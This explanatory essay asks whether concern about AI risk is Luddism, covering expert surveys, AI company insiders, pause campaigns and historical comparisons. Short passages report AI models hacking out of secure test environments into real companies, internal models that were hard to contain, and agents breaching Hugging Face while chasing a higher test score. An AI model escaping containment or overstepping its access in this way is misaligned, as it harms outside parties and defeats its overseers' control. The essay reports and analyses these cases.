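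### Can people who build AI predict what it will do?

A structural engineer can say whether a bridge will stand because engineers have built many bridges and seen some fall. Nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence. Whether it would cause a catastrophe also depends on companies, governments and armies, which AI researchers don't study.

Their forecasts give some reason for doubt. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one in the same team's survey the year before.

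Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ezra Karger and others that compared AI experts with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting world events. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. But superforecasters earn their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and that skill may not carry over to an event with no precedent. Both figures also depend on how researchers ask the question. In the same study, answers from members of the public differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on whether the question came with examples of unlikely events.

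### Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Ng

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the neural-network methods behind modern AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and he and Bengio now argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. LeCun puts the probability of such a catastrophe at effectively zero. Anyone who cites their authority to support the concern has to explain why they trust Hinton and Bengio over LeCun.

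In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) counts over 350 signatories. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. The statement gives no probability, so someone who thought the risk was small could still sign it.

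In 2015 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he accused some large companies of spreading fear of extinction to win regulation that would hurt open-source competitors. Other specialists are unconvinced for reasons that don't involve anyone's motives. In The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, three of five experts said no. In a survey of 475 AAAI members, summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AI with general human abilities. Someone who believes that has a good reason to think the danger is distant, and the reason doesn't come from ignorance of AI safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledged that experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control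 was.

### Inside the companies

Ng's accusation is hard to apply to employees who warn against their own company's products. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed. Coxon left after four months, before any of his shares vested, and told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). But he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

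Fortune (2026) quoted another researcher, Marks, saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Grace and colleagues, however, had found that seniority made little difference to how concerned published researchers were. Senior staff at AI companies may know something that academics don't, or companies such as Anthropic, with its reputation for caution, may attract and promote people who were already worried. As another reason for concern, Marks cited AI models from several developers that had hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies without being asked to.

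Two months later, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources, which is too few to show what most of the staff think. But the sources had access to systems that outside critics and survey respondents had never used, and they described test results as well as making forecasts.

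### What follows from expert worry

Hinton, Good and the optimists in the 2023 survey are all exceptions to the claim that only Luddites worry about AI, and any one of them is enough to refute it. Its defenders could make the weaker claim that *most* people who worry don't understand AI. Surveys of researchers can't test that, and many of the researchers would probably agree with it. But it gives no reason to ignore the worried people who do understand AI.

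Whether the danger is real is a separate question. Expert worry is evidence of danger only if experts would be more likely to worry about a real danger than an imaginary one. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 1 percent chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and judges that so much worry among researchers is three times as likely if it is dangerous as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the chance rises to (0.01 × 3) ÷ (0.01 × 3 + 0.99), or about 3 percent. The factor of three is only an illustration. A reader who thinks researchers worry because of science fiction, fashion or funding should use a factor closer to one, which would hardly change the estimate.

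Applying the factor again for each new name would also be a mistake. Many of the people who worry have read the same few books and talked to one another, so their opinions are far from independent. The same is true of sceptics who repeat LeCun's arguments.

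## Is there any truth in the charge, now that some critics want AI slowed or stopped?

Someone who understands AI could still be hostile to it. In 2015 Russell and Tegmark could easily answer the charge of hostility, because the goal of their movement was "not to slow down AI research". Many people who worry about AI, including Russell and Tegmark, can no longer give that answer.

### What critics have asked for

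In March 2023 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and for governments to impose it if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to check. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that people could keep using products already on the market.

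More than 31,000 people, including Russell and Musk, signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause, but the labs did not. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected them to, because they were in a "race to the bottom".

On 22 October 2025, the institute went further, calling in a one-sentence statement for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell were among the first to sign, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

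Signatories disagree about whether the text they signed calls for a ban. Russell described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The text is closer to the second description. It sets no time limit and does not name anyone to judge whether scientists agree. Proof of safety would not be enough to lift the prohibition, because the public would also have to want superintelligence.

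On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched through London to ask the heads of AI companies to support a pause. PauseAI (2026), one of the organisers, called the march the largest protest yet specifically about AI. The group wanted each company head to back a conditional "pause in principle", under which a company would stop if all the others stopped at the same time, and independent auditors would check that companies and countries kept to a treaty.

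*Photos* (Hunter, 2026) documents a march of hundreds of people in San Francisco on 11 July, from OpenAI's office to those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The marchers wanted the head of every major lab to promise publicly to pause work on frontier models, the most capable ones, if all the other major labs credibly did the same. Sloan, a novelist who had been grappling with the technology for ten years, wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that the march was not a call to outlaw language models. Sloan would not have joined a march organised around the idea that AI is bad.

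PauseAI's British branch wants the government to bar companies from developing the next generation of AI (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). On 20 October, activists in 50 American cities and campuses demanded a pause in AI development so that Congress and the public could set limits. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) describes about two dozen of them outside OpenAI, some with signs about data centers' water use.

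Some marchers probably dislike AI itself. *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* promoted another protest by quoting the blogger Scott Alexander, who estimated that about half the participants come from "random anti-data-center-type groups". *You should come to the AI protest* warned readers to expect people who never use AI, but the demand was still a conditional pause. People can support the same policy for very different reasons, so it makes sense to judge the demand by its terms.

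### Company leaders who want a slower pace

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. According to Quartz (2026), the company's conditions were that well-funded labs in several countries stop together and that each be able to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic would not stop alone, because that would only change who was in the lead. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

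ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarises a fuller plan that Amodei published on 12 September. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with the same access as employees, and the labs would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei also wanted governments, including China's, to negotiate. He thought they could most easily agree to ban narrow uses, such as making biological weapons, and would find it much harder to agree on a "speed limit" for AI that builds improved versions of itself.

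Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued. The Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes their argument that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition are breaking antitrust law and giving customers less for their money. The subscribers' lead lawyer is also worried about AI, which he said "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies govern its safety.

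A person can want AI slowed while building it for a living. But a company gives up little by supporting a pause that requires its rivals to stop too, as long as those rivals keep going. Anthropic wrote only that it "expects" it would slow down if others verifiably did. Trazzi objected that an expectation is not a commitment, which is why the marchers wanted a promise.

### The Asilomar comparison

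Molecular biologists once halted part of their own research. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading figures asked colleagues around the world to hold off on two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment, and biologists complied. One kind would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

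At Asilomar in February 1975, about 140 participants replaced the pause with rules. They matched containment to the estimated risk, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. For many experiments, they also called for weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They kept a few experiments off limits, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens. Within four years, researchers had used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria, and American regulators approved it for people with diabetes in 1982.

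Berg won a Nobel Prize for his work on recombinant DNA, and calling him an opponent of technology would be absurd. Russell and Tegmark used a similar comparison in 2015 to defend a ban on autonomous weapons, noting that biology and chemistry flourished after scientists in those fields supported bans on biological and chemical weapons. So a person can want one line of development stopped without being hostile to technology, or even to that field.

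One way to tell a cautious supporter from an opponent is to ask whether they would accept the technology once their conditions were met. The Future of Life Institute looked forward to "a long AI summer" in 2023, and in its 2025 press release it called for AI tools for health, energy and education. But the actor Stephen Fry, who signed the 2025 statement, said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If that is right, nobody can ever meet the first condition, and Fry's position amounts to permanent opposition to superintelligence, though not to AI in general, let alone all technology.

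The comparison with Asilomar is weaker in other respects. Berg and his colleagues asked for a pause in their own kind of work, and it lasted less than a year. Most people who signed the institute's appeals don't train frontier models, so they are asking others to stop. The biologists gave up a small part of their field, whereas frontier models are the main business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The biologists also had a reasonable idea of how to contain a bacterium, but nobody has a comparable idea of how to contain superintelligence. That is a reason to expect an AI pause to last longer and cost more, but it's also why its supporters think it's necessary.

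### Does the record of false alarms count?

According to the track-record argument, people have feared many technologies that turned out well, so fears about AI are probably wrong too. The Luddites are the standard example, but their fears were partly justified. Lancashire's handloom weavers lost more than half their pay between about 1805 and 1820. Machines were only part of the reason, because few mills had power looms before 1815. Newcomers had also crowded into a trade that was quick to learn, and war had disrupted exports. Power looms then destroyed the trade over the following decades.

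The economic historian Robert Allen found a similar delay for British workers in general. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent but real wages by only 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Other historians, including Gregory Clark, estimate larger wage gains in the early period, so ITIF has some grounds for calling the pessimistic account contested. Even if they are right, a weaver who lost a livelihood in 1820 got little from the wages of 1880, so the record offers some reassurance about work in the long run but much less to people whose jobs disappear first.

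Humanity's survival of earlier technologies gives hardly any reassurance about extinction from AI. If twenty earlier technologies had each had a 5 percent chance of wiping out humanity, the chance of surviving all twenty would have been 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so surviving them all would be no great surprise. Electric lighting and radio were surely far safer than that, but people know this from how lamps and radios work, and they would have to judge AI by how it works too.

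Nobody could look back on a record that included human extinction, because nobody would be left. A weaver could lose a job, but later generations could still find better ones and conclude that things had worked out. Gizmodo made this point against ITIF in its coverage of the Luddite Award, noting that looms never threatened humanity's survival. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion of an essay by Amodei, mocks the hope that humanity will pull through because it always has, comparing this to the luck of Inspector Clouseau, the bungling film detective.

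Defenders of the argument can reply that if most past predictions of disaster were wrong, people should discount the next one, even if the record is little guide to the technologies themselves. That is a reasonable starting point, but false alarms are hard to count fairly, because a warning that people act on can look false afterwards. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase the gases out from 1987, and the ozone layer is now recovering. Someone who looked only at whether the disaster happened would count this warning as a false alarm.

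### Has alarm held AI back?

ITIF (2016) predicted that alarm would erode support for AI, but investment has grown since then. Stanford University's AI Index put corporate investment in AI in 2024 at $252 billion, more than thirteen times the 2014 figure. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in the month when the company suggested that a slowdown might be good for the world.

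Critics quoted by Bloomberg accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by describing how dangerous they are. If they are right, the warnings may even have attracted investors, which is the opposite of the effect ITIF described.

ITIF also worried about public support, and it has a better case on that point. In a US poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement, 73 percent wanted robust regulation and 5 percent supported the status quo, which the institute described as unregulated development. However, the institute was campaigning for regulation, and the poll can't show whether warnings of extinction caused these opinions. People may have disliked what they saw of AI.

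One slowdown came from a failure of control, as Russell and Tegmark had predicted. In 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

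The stronger modern version of ITIF's worry is that frightened voters and officials may demand regulation that delays useful products, and that the people who would have benefited will never find out what they missed. When Amodei proposed safety rules, David Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive even when regulation delays some of its products by years.

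Golden Rice, a product of the same genetic engineering that the biologists debated at Asilomar, may be the best evidence that slowing a technology can do harm. Its inventors described it in 2000. It contains a substance that the body turns into vitamin A, and a lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Campaigners opposed it, and regulators put genetically modified crops through far more tests than ordinary ones. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it, but a court revoked the permit in 2024. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that, in India alone, the delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life over roughly a decade.

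Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, however, argued in 2016 that the rice was late mainly because it was not ready, since the modified plants had yielded less than ordinary ones in trials. Even if fear did cause the delay, the case shows only that caution about a fairly safe technology can do great harm. Whether caution about AI is worth the harm it might do depends on how dangerous AI is.

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers the risk of catastrophe. As a rough calculation, suppose powerful AI would bring the same benefit every year for a century, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it. A six-month pause would give up half a year of that benefit, or 0.5 percent of the total. On these assumptions, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. The calculation leaves out people who would die waiting for a cure,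 which counts against the pause, and people a catastrophe would kill, which counts for it. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million should oppose even a short pause. Someone who puts it at 5 percent could support one, but would first have to explain how six months would make AI safer. An open-ended prohibition needs a stronger justification, because it gives up more of the benefit each year.

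### Those who accept the name

Some critics of AI think "Luddite" is a compliment. Brian Merchant's 2023 book *Blood in the Machine* presents the Luddites as workers defending their livelihoods. Brookings drew on the book to define a modern Luddite as someone who refuses to treat a technology as inevitable and demands that it "serve the many, not just the few". A similar defence in Fortune (2023) described the Luddites as skilled users of the textile technology of their time.

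Andi Zeisler argued in Salon in July 2026 that it was time to reclaim the word "Luddite". She cited a speech in which the US senator Chris Murphy criticised technology companies for valuing efficiency above the treatment of workers, then said he was not a Luddite. Zeisler thought he had just made a Luddite argument, and that his denial showed how well two centuries of smears had worked.

This defence corrects the history, but it has little to do with AI escaping human control. The Luddites objected because the machines did what their owners wanted. Most of their grievance would have gone if the weavers had owned the looms and shared the profits. Common ownership would not make a superintelligence with the wrong objective any safer, because it would not obey its new owners either. If engineers learned to control AI perfectly, that could ease fears of losing control but might increase worries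 about the power of AI's owners, who would have an obedient and highly capable workforce.

The two concerns do overlap on who should make decisions about AI. The Future of Life Institute wrote in 2023 that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and its 2025 statement made public support a condition. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* calls for democratic oversight of AI because of surveillance, misinformation, copyright theft and data centers. It doesn't mention extinction, but the group still helped PauseAI organise the London march in February.

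Russell and Tegmark rejected the label in 2015, writing that their position was "not Luddism, but common sense". They had a practical reason to do so, because they wanted AI researchers to join them and few would join a movement named after people who broke machines. TechCentral, by contrast, published a reply to ITIF whose writer was happy to be called a Luddite if Musk was one, while agreeing that innovation matters for growth.
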